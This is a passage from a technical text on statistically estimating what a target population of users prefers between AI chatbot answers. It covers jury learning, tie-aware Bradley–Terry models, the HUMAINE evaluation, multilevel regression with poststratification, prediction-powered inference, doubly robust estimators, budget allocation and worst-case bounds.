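MRP predicts a group's average, but one can also predict each rater's verdicts and then combine them. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) does this using 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. Like a film recommendation service, the system predicts how a particular person would rate something new. It uses the text of a comment and what it has learned about an annotator's groups and personal habits to predict that annotator's rating, even if the comment is not in the training data.

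The developer then specifies the makeup of a twelve-seat jury, for example six women and four Black jurors. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the seats, predicts their ratings and combines the predictions into a verdict. The seats weight groups as population shares do in MRP, although a developer may deliberately give extra seats to the people a comment targets.

A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.90 points. Adding the annotators' group traits reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their identities reduced it to 0.61. The error fell especially far for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65. When Gordon and colleagues predicted the average rating of ten particular people, the error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the classifier. Some of that advantage comes from using the identities of the ten raters,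 which don't help predict the public's average.

The researchers also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members found in the training data, and they reversed the classifier's decision on 13.6% of comments. People disagreed more about the reversed comments than about the others.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from information about individual annotators, which doesn't help predict the judgments of people who never rated anything. Demographic traits do little to predict the ratings of new annotators. A jury can therefore change the mix of people in the dataset, but it can't remove differences between annotators and users in the same group. Later research has moved closer to MRP's goal. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, describes a shift from predicting individual annotators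 to predicting groups and then the spread of opinion in a population.

### Comparisons that end in a tie

When people compare answers from two chatbots, they often see no difference. The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties, and *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) explains that Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, counted each tie as both a win and a loss. This makes 100 people who see no difference look the same as 50 who strongly prefer one answer and 50 who strongly prefer the other.

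Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, use an extension called the Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, which treats a tie as an outcome of its own. If η is the advantage of model A over model B, and ν measures how readily people declare a tie, then

probability that A wins = e^η / Z

probability of a tie = ν / Z

probability that B wins = e^−η / Z

where Z = e^η + e^−η + ν. Suppose η is 0.2. With a ν of 0.22, A wins 54% of the time, B wins 36%, and 10% of comparisons are ties. With a ν of 3.7, the figures are 21%, 14% and 64%. A gets 60% of the decided votes in both cases, but far fewer people care about the difference in the second.

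To make the model hierarchical, the researchers let η depend on the rater:

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (1/√3) × (u_A − u_B)

Here θ is a chatbot's overall skill, and u is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The factor of 1/√3 keeps the three adjustments from having too much combined influence. If chatbot A leads chatbot B by 0.2 overall, but the adjustments for older people favour B by 0.2, A's lead among older people is 0.2 − 0.2/√3, or 0.08, and A gets 54% of their decided votes instead of 60%.

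Partial pooling keeps the adjustments small unless the data support larger ones. Under the model's prior, a typical adjustment is only about 0.08. To project the results onto the population, the researchers average each chatbot's adjustments, weighted by census shares, and add the result to the chatbot's skill. Because the adjustments for different traits are added together, the researchers need only the separate census totals for age, ethnicity and politics.

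### HUMAINE

Petrova and colleagues built this model for HUMAINE, an evaluation of 28 chatbots by 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They recruited participants in 22 overlapping groups, or strata: six defined by age, eight by ethnicity and eight by politics. Each group contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

Participants chose their own topics and sent the same messages to two anonymous chatbots for at least three rounds. They then picked a winner or declared a tie on four specific qualities and overall. After the results were weighted to US and UK census data, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 chatbots.

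Age made the most difference to the rankings. On average, a chatbot's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 or over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Older people also declared more ties overall (12.5%, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group).

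The rank shifts exaggerate the disagreement, because many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable. But the groups had similar numbers of comparisons, so chance doesn't easily explain why age mattered more than politics or ethnicity.

On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, compared with 10% when raters chose an overall winner. The chatbots may have been equally safe, but the researchers also suggest that ordinary conversations rarely test these qualities. If so, projecting the safety ratings onto the census would make them representative of the population, but they would still be weak evidence of how safe the chatbots are.

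All three researchers work for Prolific, a company that sells access to research participants and therefore benefits from evidence that the choice of participants matters. Every rater came from its platform, so even after the census weighting, paid participants could still differ from members of the public in the same demographic group. The researchers had no independent sample of the public to check the projection against, and they didn't adjust for gender or education.

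The chatbots date from 2025, so the ranking is out of date, and the pattern by age may not hold for newer chatbots. HUMAINE has continued to collect votes, and the version that Khalaf and colleagues used had 174,000 votes covering 33 models.

### A test on small samples

HUMAINE shows how to build such a model but not how accurate its group estimates are. Testing that requires a population whose answers are already known. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, used a Korean survey of 8,675 people for this. The questions were about media use, such as whether people used YouTube, messaging apps or paid subscriptions, not about preferences between AI answers.

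Kim divided people into 14 segments by sex and age, drew samples of 50 to 800 respondents, and compared ten ways of estimating each segment's answers. The full survey provided the correct figures. Kim fixed the methods and the rules for declaring a winner before running the comparison, which used 200 random samples of each size. In a second version, Kim removed one segment at a time from the sample and tried to predict its answers from those of the other segments. A third version used answers from 2024 to predict those from 2025.

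Two of the methods used synthetic respondents, which were AI personas answering the survey. One method measured the personas' errors on the segments in the sample, fitted a trend by age and subtracted it. The table gives average errors in percentage points when the sample could include every segment, with the better of two AI models providing the personas:

| Method | 50 people | 100 people | 400 people | 800 people |
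|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each segment's own average | 13.0 | 10.9 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| MRP | 8.8 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Corrected synthetic respondents | 8.7 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Overall average for every segment | 13.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 11.3 |

MRP with 100 respondents was about as accurate as direct estimates with 400. Raking did no better than the direct estimates because it can't share information between segments. The corrected personas matched MRP at 50 respondents but improved little with more respondents, probably because a straight-line trend by age can't describe all their errors.

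When samples were small, reusing the previous year's survey of 9,699 people worked better than any of these methods, with an error of 3.7 points. A developer with a large set of verdicts from last year should therefore not replace it with a small new sample, although preferences between chatbots may change faster than media habits.

For segments that were missing from the sample, the errors were:

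| Method | 50 people | 200 people | 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRP | 11.1 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Corrected synthetic respondents | 9.5 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| Synthetic figures as a starting point | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| MRP with synthetic figures as a covariate | 8.3 | 5.4 | 3.7 |

The third row didn't improve with more data because its method keeps the personas' figure for any segment that has no real respondents. The method starts from that figure, p, and updates it to (y + pκ) / (n + κ), where n is the number of real respondents in the segment, y is how many of them said yes, and κ determines how much the starting figure counts. If a segment has no respondents, y and n are both zero, so the estimate is always p.

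The last row adds the personas' figures to the regression as a *covariate*, or predictor. The regression uses the other segments to estimate how closely the personas' pattern follows the real one, and adjusts for it. If the personas overstate YouTube use in every segment but correctly show that it falls with age, the regression can use the age pattern and discard the inflated level.

Under Kim's rules, synthetic respondents never beat MRP as estimators. They had a lower average error on missing segments at 50 respondents, but the result varied too much between draws to count. The covariate helped on missing segments at every sample size with personas from Google's Gemini. With personas from LG's EXAONE, it helped only up to 100 respondents, and by less than a point. Kim tried the covariate only after seeing the main results, so it needs testing on other data.

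Personas can't fill every gap. The set Kim used contained nobody under 19, so its "teenagers" were all 19, while the survey's teenagers ranged from 10 to 19. Adjusting the weights could not have supplied the missing ages.

The samples came from the same survey as the correct answers, so within each segment the sample and the target differed only by chance. Kim's results are therefore good evidence that partial pooling helps in segments with little data, but they don't show that it can correct the bias in a pool of crowdworkers. Kim also scored each segment separately and didn't average the segments into a population estimate. MRP's advantage might be smaller for that estimate, because random errors in different segments partly cancel out.

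Even under these favourable conditions, MRP's 95% intervals were too narrow. They contained the true figure 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800, because more data narrowed the intervals but didn't remove the errors in the model's assumptions. When Kim used the 2024 answers to predict 2025, the intervals contained the true figure 69% of the time with 50 respondents and 52% with 800.

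### When the model misleads

Partial pooling works well only if the traits in the regression predict the verdicts. Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, tested it on 89 issues, using national samples of about 1,500 people to estimate opinion in each state. Its accuracy varied greatly and depended on having strong predictors. They add that the quality of the estimates is hard to judge from a single sample when the true values are unknown, as they usually are for a developer.

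A regression can also miss *interactions*, in which the effect of one trait depends on another. HUMAINE's model assumes, for example, that being over 55 changes a person's preferences by the same amount whatever their politics. When Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption on how often people declared ties, interactions between pairs of traits explained 7% to 50% of the variation between groups. Some of that is noise because some groups are small. The British data included only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK, and at a typical tie rate of 11%, the standard error for a group that size is about 6 points. The test also covered only ties, so it doesn't show whether interactions affect which chatbot people prefer.

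There is better evidence of interactions in safety ratings. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) used multilevel models to analyse 252 people's ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations. It found strong combined effects of ethnicity and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. It also found a distinctive effect of education among Indigenous raters, but that result is much less certain because there were only ten of them.

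A developer can add interactions to the regression, but their number grows quickly with the number of traits, as *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) points out. Eight traits have 28 possible pairs and 56 possible groups of three. Partial pooling makes it safer to include many interactions because it shrinks those with little support. However, it will also shrink a real effect that appears only in a small group.

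Missing groups are most harmful when traits interact. Suppose the ten older raters who aren't confident with computers had never joined the health pool, and that confidence makes no difference to younger raters' verdicts. The regression would estimate from the younger raters that confidence has no effect, and would apply that estimate to older people. It would therefore predict that 45% of the missing group prefer A, the same share as among confident older raters. The population estimate would be 9 points too high, the same error as if a quality filter had removed these raters, and the error couldn't be detected from the data. Kim's test was easier because when one segment was missing, the sample still included people of the same age and the other sex.

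MRP also does not correct for who chooses to respond within a cell. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) notes that the standard method takes the sample as given, and adds a model of which conversations receive feedback. Suppose 20% of the users in every group are dissatisfied, and they are twice as likely as the others to rate an answer. Dissatisfied users will then provide a third of the ratings in every group, and pooling the groups will make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

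## Correcting proxy ratings with a small sample from the target population

Weights and regression models can't show that a pool's older raters judge differently from older users, because neither uses verdicts from the users. Even 100 verdicts from randomly chosen users provide some evidence of the difference. These are too few for a precise estimate on their own, but a developer can use them to measure and remove the error in a much larger set of cheap ratings.

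### Prediction-powered inference

Suppose the developer wants to compare two versions of the health assistant, A and B, on 2,000 questions. Users prefer A's answers 44% of the time overall, but the developer doesn't know this. An AI judge compares the two answers to every question and prefers A on 55%. The developer then picks 100 of the questions at random and asks a different, randomly drawn user to compare the answers to each one:

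| | User prefers A | User prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers A | 41 | 16 | 57 |
| Judge prefers B | 5 | 38 | 43 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The judge and the users agree on 79 questions, but the judge picks A too often by 11 percentage points. Subtracting that error from the judge's overall 55% gives 44%.

This method is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, write the estimate of an average as

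estimate = (1/N) Σ f_i − (1/n) Σ (f_j − Y_j)

where f is the judge's verdict (1 for A, 0 for B) and Y is a user's. The left-hand sum covers all N = 2,000 questions, and the right-hand sum covers the n = 100 that users also rated. On average, the judge's verdicts in the two sums cancel, which leaves the users' average. This holds however bad the judge is, as long as the 100 questions and users are random draws from the target. The developer must also fix the judge beforehand. If the developer adjusts the judge's prompt until it fits those 100 verdicts, the measured error will be too small.

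The estimate's standard error is

√( Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N )

The judge and the users differ on 21% of the questions, with an average difference of 0.11, so Var(f − Y) is 0.21 − 0.11², or 0.198. Var(f) is 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.248. The standard error is therefore √(0.00198 + 0.00012), or about 4.6 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 human ratings alone. The formula treats the two sets of questions as separate, but the 100 are among the 2,000, so the exact figure is about 4.5. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human comparisons, so a million more judge ratings would hardly reduce it.

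PPI removes the judge's bias, but the 100 human ratings with PPI are only about as precise as 118 without it. Better predictions save more labels. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labelled images with PPI and 449 without it. To detect a link between income and private health insurance, they needed 5,569 labels with PPI and 6,653 without it. In all their applications, the intervals based on predictions alone missed the true value.

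### Tuning the correction

PPI can also do worse than ignoring the judge. If the judge and the users had agreed on only 69 of the 100 questions, with the same totals for each, the standard error would have been 5.6 points. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, prevent this by adding a setting, λ, that controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = average Y + λ × (average f on all items − average f on the human-rated items)

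When λ is 0, the formula gives the human average, and when λ is 1, it gives ordinary PPI. The judge's ratings adjust the human average for the particular questions sampled. The judge prefers A on 57% of the sampled questions but only 55% of all questions, which suggests that the sample happened to favour A slightly, so the users' 46% should come down a little.

The value that minimises the variance is

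λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

where Cov(Y, f) is the covariance, a measure of how far the two sets of verdicts rise and fall together. For the health assistant, λ is 0.57, so the estimate falls by 0.57 × 2 points, to 44.9%.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 55% | 1.1 points | – |
| 100 human ratings alone | 46% | 5.0 points | 100 |
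| PPI | 44% | 4.6 points | 118 |
| PPI with λ = 0.57 | 44.9% | 4.0 points | 152 |

The judge's own interval, roughly 53% to 57%, is narrow but excludes the true value. The tuned interval, 37% to 53%, contains the true value but also includes 50%, so the developer still can't tell which version users prefer. To rule out an even split with an estimate of 44%, the developer would need about 263 human ratings without the judge, or about 176 with it.

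The same correction works for a Bradley–Terry score, because fitting one is a form of logistic regression, which PPI++ covers. The judge's verdicts give A a score 0.20 above B's, while the corrected 44% gives A a score 0.24 below B's. But PPI corrects an average and doesn't identify which of the judge's 2,000 verdicts are wrong, so subtracting 11 points doesn't make the individual verdicts usable as training labels.

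### The limit on savings

The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones limits how much the judge can help. If that correlation is ρ, each human rating can become worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

ratings, no matter how many judge ratings the developer buys. In the health example, ρ is 0.60, so the limit is 1.56. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can beat this limit when verdicts are yes-or-no and the developer picks the human-rated items uniformly at random. The proof treats both sets of scores as black boxes, so it doesn't cover methods that use the content of each item.

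They also prove that a judge no better than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The result applies when the judge's agreement with the human verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score. The squared correlation then can't exceed one half, so the limit above can't exceed two.

For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. At best, the judge catches all 100 of the model's mistakes and wrongly rejects 100 correct answers. Half of the answers it rejects are then right, so the developer still needs many human labels to find out how often the model is wrong. The squared correlation between the judge's grades and the human labels is 0.44, so each human label used with the judge is worth at most 1.8 human labels used alone.

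The score in this theorem can also be a win rate, as in the health comparison. There, the judge agrees with users 79% of the time, while A wins 44% of comparisons and B 56%, so the condition doesn't hold and the theorem doesn't guarantee a limit of two. The savings are still small because the correlation is only 0.60. Dorner and colleagues also found small savings in practice. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbots, the limit came close to two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the limit passed two only when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

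The savings can be larger if the judge is more accurate than the model it evaluates. This may happen because judging is easier than answering, or because a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the savings factor rises from two to four. Having judges give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts consistently helped on MMLU, but the factor stayed below two for the strongest models. The limit applies to any biased rater, including crowdworkers who stand in for experts.

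High agreement between a judge and human raters doesn't guarantee that the judge will reduce the number of human ratings needed. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge randomly marks 90% of its answers correct, the judge's marks will be right for 82% of the answers, but their correlation with the true marks will be zero. High agreement also doesn't keep the bias small. In the worst case, a judge with 85% agreement misstates a model's score by 15 points in either direction, so it could rank two models in the wrong order even if their true scores differed by almost 30 points. The bias can also change from one model to the next, so a developer needs new human ratings for each version of the assistant.

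### Human ratings from the wrong people

PPI corrects the judge's estimate towards the views of the people who supplied the human ratings. If the developer had taken the 100 human verdicts from the original pool, in which 60% prefer A, the corrected estimate would be 55 − (57 − 60) = 58%, which is further from the truth than the judge's own 55%. With more ratings from that pool, the corrected estimate would settle at 60%. Questions that raters skip cause the same problem, because the correction measures the judge's error only on the questions they answered.

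Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a version of PPI for this case that weights each human-rated item by how common its type is in the target relative to the sample. This version assumes exchangeability and requires the exact weights. They tested it on census data after changing the proportion of women, so they knew the weights. A developer with a pool of contractors has to estimate the weights, and the estimates may be wrong.

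### The doubly robust estimator

Guerdan and colleagues designed their estimator for this situation. It uses no human verdicts from the target population, only the pool's verdicts and a sample of the target's people and content. As before, W stands for a rater's recorded traits together with the content. The method has two parts:

- An *outcome model*, μ̂, predicts the verdict from W and an AI judge's persona rating. The developer trains this model on the pool's verdicts.
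- A *weight*, α̂, is the post-stratification weight for each kind of person and content, divided by the probability that the rater completes the task. If a group's weight is 9 but only half its members finish, it becomes 18 for those who do. Unfinished ratings get a weight of zero.

The estimate is

average of μ̂ over the target + average of α̂ × (Y − μ̂) over the pool

The left-hand term predicts the target's verdicts, and the right-hand term corrects the prediction by its weighted errors on the pool.

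To see why this works, let μ and α be the correct versions of the two parts. Weighting the pool by α reproduces the target's mix, so the average of μ̂ over the target equals the pool's average of αμ̂, and the true value equals the pool's average of αμ. The expected error is therefore the pool's average of

αμ̂ + α̂(μ − μ̂) − αμ = (α̂ − α)(μ − μ̂)

This is a product of two errors, so it disappears if either is zero. An estimator with this property is *doubly robust*.

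In the health pool, older people who aren't confident with computers are 5% of the raters but 45% of the users, and 25% of them prefer A. Suppose the outcome model predicts 35% for them, the weight is 6 instead of 9, or both, and everything else is correct:

| Prediction for this group | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (correct) | 6 | 44% |
| 35% | 9 (correct) | 44% |
| 35% | 6 | 45.5% |

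With both errors, the estimate is 1.5 points too high (0.05 × 3 × 10). The outcome model alone would give 48.5%, and the wrong weights alone would give about 47%.

Real models are never exactly right, so whether a confidence interval is valid depends on how fast their errors shrink as the data grow. The *product-of-errors condition* requires the typical error in the outcome model, multiplied by the typical error in the weights, to shrink faster than 1/√N, where N is the size of the target sample. If the data grow 16-fold, sampling noise falls to a quarter, so each model's error only needs to fall to slightly less than half for the product to fall to less than a quarter. One model can improve more slowly if the other improves faster, but the theorem requires both errors to approach zero.

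The persona ratings are only one input to the outcome model, so they don't have to be accurate. The model learns faster if the ratings track people's verdicts, and it can learn to ignore them if they don't, as a regression can when synthetic respondents are a covariate.

Estimating the weights is hard when W includes text. The usual approach trains one model for the ratio of target to pool and another for the completion rate, then divides, which magnifies small errors. Guerdan and colleagues instead train a single network to find the function β that minimises

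pool average of C × β² − 2 × target average of β

where C is 1 for a completed rating and 0 otherwise. They call this a *Riesz loss*. For the older people who aren't confident with computers, if all of them finish, it comes to 0.05β² − 0.9β, which is lowest at β = 9, the correct weight.

PPI is closely related. It remains unbiased even with a useless judge when the developer chooses at random which items users rate, because the probability that an item has a human rating is then known and the weights contain no error.

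### Tests on synthetic data, PRISM and DICES

Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimator on three datasets, varying how much the pool differed from the target, how many raters dropped out, and how good the persona ratings were. The first dataset was fully synthetic. For PRISM, they used 1,000 real conversations, with controversial topics in the source data and unguided conversations in the target. For DICES, each source conversation contained one type of harm, while each target conversation contained several. For both PRISM and DICES, the source had the demographic mix of DICES's raters, and the target had the mix in the US census.

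The table gives interval coverage (the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value), averaged over the conditions. RePPI is a variant of PPI that first retrains the judge's predictions on human ratings.

| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
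| Doubly robust, two separate weight models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, Riesz loss | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The Riesz version's intervals had coverage closest to 95% on all three datasets, though they were still too narrow on DICES. Part of its advantage over RePPI comes from wider intervals (1.68 points against 1.36 on PRISM's 100-point scale), but its estimates were also more accurate, with an average error of 0.46 points against 0.63. How the weights were learned mattered as much as double robustness, since the version with two separate weight models did worse than RePPI on DICES.

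Plain inverse weighting had an average error of 25.5 points on PRISM, compared with 1.3 for no weighting. Guerdan and colleagues note that this method is very noisy when some weights are large, but the error hardly varied between trials, which suggests a systematic fault. One possible cause is that their formula divides by the number of raters rather than by the sum of the weights. If the true average were 75 and the estimated weights averaged two thirds instead of 1, the estimate would be 50. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as post-stratification does, prevents this error. The doubly robust estimator is less exposed to it because its weights multiply only the outcome model's errors, not the full ratings.

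These tests are weaker evidence about people than the table suggests. GPT-5 generated all of PRISM's "human" ratings by role-playing raters with given demographics, so that test shows only that the estimator can recover an AI model's average rating. The human ratings in DICES came from real people. Most of the persona ratings in both datasets were made by adding error to the "human" ratings, usually so that the two correlated at 0.6. Ratings from real AI personas on DICES correlated with the human ratings at 0.43 at most, although several gave coverage comparable to the artificial ones.

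The method also assumes exchangeability, which means that people with the same recorded traits judge alike. The DICES test could not have shown whether this assumption holds, because both groups' ratings came from the same set of raters. In the health example, a developer who recorded only age would still get 50% instead of 44%.

An estimate from a random sample of users doesn't depend on this assumption. A developer who has such a sample can still use the pool by treating the outcome model's predictions as the f in PPI and correcting them with the users' verdicts. PPI works with predictions from any model, not just an AI judge, as long as the developer trains the model without the verdicts used for the correction.

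### Spending a budget

A small random sample of the target population is usually the most valuable data to buy, because it is the only one of these sources that can reveal a within-group difference. The people who respond must be a random sample, not just the people invited. If only the keenest tenth of users answer, they are another unrepresentative pool, and the developer needs to weight their answers too.

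Collecting one verdict from each of 100 people, all on different questions, is better than collecting ten from each of ten people. If verdicts from the same person correlate at 0.1, the ten-person sample is worth only about 53 independent ratings. Recruiting more people costs more, so collecting two or three verdicts from each person may be a sensible compromise.

The sample can usually follow the target's proportions, which in the health example means 60 older users and 40 younger ones. If earlier data show that the judge's errors vary more in one group, that group should get more ratings. The best allocation gives each group ratings in proportion to its share of the target multiplied by the standard deviation of the judge's errors in that group. If that deviation is twice as large for older users, they should get 75 of the 100 ratings (0.6 × 2 against 0.4 × 1). The developer must then weight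 the two groups back to 60:40.

The same logic applies to choosing items. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses past data or an AI judge to estimate how people will answer, then sets a probability of collecting a human verdict for each prompt and pair of models, within a budget. Items are drawn at random with those probabilities, so a developer who knows them can weight the results correctly. If people rated only the items on which the AI judge seems unsure, its confident mistakes would go uncorrected.

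*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a rule for dividing money between cheap scores and human labels. In the notation of PPI, the variance is Var(f)/N + Var(f − Y)/n. If a judge rating costs c_f and a human rating costs c_Y, the best ratio is

n/N = √( (Var(f − Y) × c_f) / (Var(f) × c_Y) )

At this ratio, human ratings' share of the budget equals their share of the variance. If a user's rating costs $2 and a judge's costs 1 cent, the health developer has spent $200 on human ratings and $20 on judge ratings, so human ratings account for 91% of the spending and 94% of the variance. The best split of the same $220 would be about 102 human ratings and 1,600 judge ratings, which would reduce the standard error by only a hundredth of a point.

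The paper's own experiment was further from the optimum. It used 1,000 prompts and 50 human labels, and about 90% of the uncertainty came from the labels, which suggests that it needed more of them. The method still ranked the systems with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. A developer who only needs to rank versions can therefore spend less on human ratings than one who needs an accurate percentage.

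*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calculates how many ratings to buy from each of several proxies, such as a small model, a large model and crowdworkers. In its tests, the best plan relied on cheap proxies when the budget was small and shifted to more expensive, accurate ones as the budget grew.

### When to drop the proxies

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic write that PPI++ intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this is guaranteed only for large samples. The developer has to estimate λ from the same few human ratings, and mistakes in λ add noise. If the ratings are normally distributed and judge ratings are unlimited, the variance relative to human ratings alone is

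1 − ρ² + (1 + ρ²)/(n − 1)

The ρ² after the minus sign is the saving, and the last term is the cost of estimating λ. The total is below 1 only if ρ is greater than 1/√(n − 2), the threshold that Mani and colleagues give. The formula gives these approximate values:

| Correlation with people | What 20 human ratings become worth | What 100 become worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 19 | 100 |
| 0.23 | 20 | 104 |
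| 0.43 | 23 | 121 |
| 0.60 | 28 | 153 |
| 0.80 | 45 | 266 |

The correlations of 0.23 and 0.43 come from the GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 personas on DICES. The figures are only a guide for yes-or-no verdicts, because these aren't normally distributed.

Using the same ratings to set λ and to compute the estimate also introduces a small bias and tends to make the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues recommend *cross-fitting*, which sets λ on one half of the ratings and computes the estimate on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. Cross-fitting raises the correlation needed for any benefit from 0.24 to 0.35 with 20 ratings, and from 0.10 to 0.14 with 100.

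If there are too few human ratings to measure the correlation well, the developer should decide beforehand whether to use the judge, based on its record on similar material with similar people. Choosing afterwards whichever method gives the narrower interval would make the result look more certain than it is.

A proxy that improves an estimate can still cost more than it saves. When a judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.23 with human ratings, adding them to 100 human ratings gives at most the precision of 104 human ratings. Collecting four more ratings from users would cost $8, while the 2,000 judge ratings cost $20.

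## Setting bounds on the error and testing the prediction

A developer can't always get a random sample of users, and even a good sample leaves out people who refuse to answer. Nobody knows what those people would say, but the developer can often estimate how many there are, and that number limits how wrong the result can be.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose the raters cover groups that make up 85% of the target population, and 48% of the people in those groups prefer answer A to answer B. If everyone in the other 15% prefers B, overall support for A is 0.85 × 48% = 40.8%. If everyone in that 15% prefers A, it is 40.8% + 15% = 55.8%. The data therefore don't determine which answer the majority prefers. The width of this range always equals the share of the population that the raters don't cover, so adding more raters from the covered groups can't reduce it.

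The economist Charles Manski set out this reasoning in 1989. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies it to a US election poll from the summer of 2024. Among the respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump, with a margin of sampling error of 2.5 points. But only about 1.4% of the voters the pollsters tried to reach had answered. With no assumptions about the rest, the result becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. The second margin is much larger, although the two aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a 95% margin and the second is the typical error in the worst case.

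By this standard, a pool of contractors covers almost nobody, since few users would ever sign up for a crowdwork site. The 85% in the example already depends on exchangeability, which lets a 60-year-old rater represent 60-year-old users. Weighting doesn't avoid the problem. Dominitz and Manski show that recording respondents' traits doesn't narrow the range at all if nothing is known about the people who didn't answer.

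To narrow it, the developer has to limit how different the absent people could be:

| Assumption about the absent 15% | Overall preference for A | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% to 55.8% | Undetermined |
| Between 30% and 70% prefer A | 45.3% to 51.3% | Undetermined |
| Within 20 points of the covered groups | 45.0% to 51.0% | Undetermined |
| Within 10 points of the covered groups | 46.5% to 49.5% | B |

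B wins unless more than 61.3% of the absent people prefer A, which is 13.3 points above the share in the covered groups. The developer can compare that 13.3-point difference with the gaps between groups that did take part. If none of those gaps exceeds 8 points, a limit of 10 points is reasonable. In the health example, older and younger raters differ by 25 points, so a limit of 10 would be hard to defend.

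Agreement among AI judges can't replace outside evidence of their accuracy. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that without such evidence, the true share can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, however many models agree. The models' verdicts could be unrelated to the truth, and any true share would then fit the data.

Minimum accuracy rates do give bounds. If a judge picks A on at least a share a of the questions where users prefer A, and B on at least a share b of those where users prefer B, then

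(w + b − 1) / b ≤ true share ≤ w / a

where w is how often the judge picks A. In the earlier check on 100 questions, the health assistant's judge picked A on 41 of the 46 questions where the user did, and B on 38 of the other 54. Allowing for chance, the developer might trust only that a is at least 80% and b at least 60%. The judge picks A on 55% of all questions, so the true share is between 25% and 69%. Tuned prediction-powered inference gave 37% to 53% from the same ratings, so it is the better method when the developer has a random sample. The bounds are useful when only a minimum accuracy is known, for instance from an earlier validation on similar material.

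Developers who use several judges should record which model gave each verdict. Chen and colleagues applied their method to toxicity labels from three models. Checking each model's accuracy separately made the range about half as wide as it was when they stored only the number of votes.

### How large a difference would reverse the verdict?

A similar calculation works for within-group differences. Weighting the health pool by age gives an estimate of exactly 50%. If older users prefer A by d points less than older raters do, and younger users match younger raters, the true figure is

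50 − 0.6 × d

A one-point difference in either direction is enough to decide whether A or B wins, so the developer should report that the data don't favour either answer. The actual difference is 10 points, which gives 44%.

Weighting by both age and confidence with computers puts the share of users who prefer A at 44%. For a tie, that share would have to be 6 points higher among users than among matching raters, on average across the groups. That margin is not comfortable, because the average error in the Pew Research Center's test of online samples was still 6.0 points after the best weighting.

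Often the developer knows a trait for the raters but not for the target population. Hartman and Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, suggest trying every plausible population share and recalculating the estimate. Among older health raters, 45% of those confident with computers prefer A, compared with 25% of the others. The estimate therefore depends on the share of older users who are confident:

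| Older users confident with computers | Estimated preference for A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 41% |
| 25% | 44% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 100% | 53% |

The developer needs only good evidence that the share is below 75%, which is much easier to get than the exact figure. A short survey of older users could provide it. Hartman and Huang ran the same analysis on a 2020 election poll in Michigan, using respondents' interest in the election. Varying the interested share from 0% to 100% barely changed Joe Biden's lead, so they could leave that trait out of the weights.

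For a trait that nobody recorded, Hartman and Huang give a general formula. Let w be the weights, scaled to average 1, and let their error be the difference between them and the ideal weights, which would include the missing trait. Then

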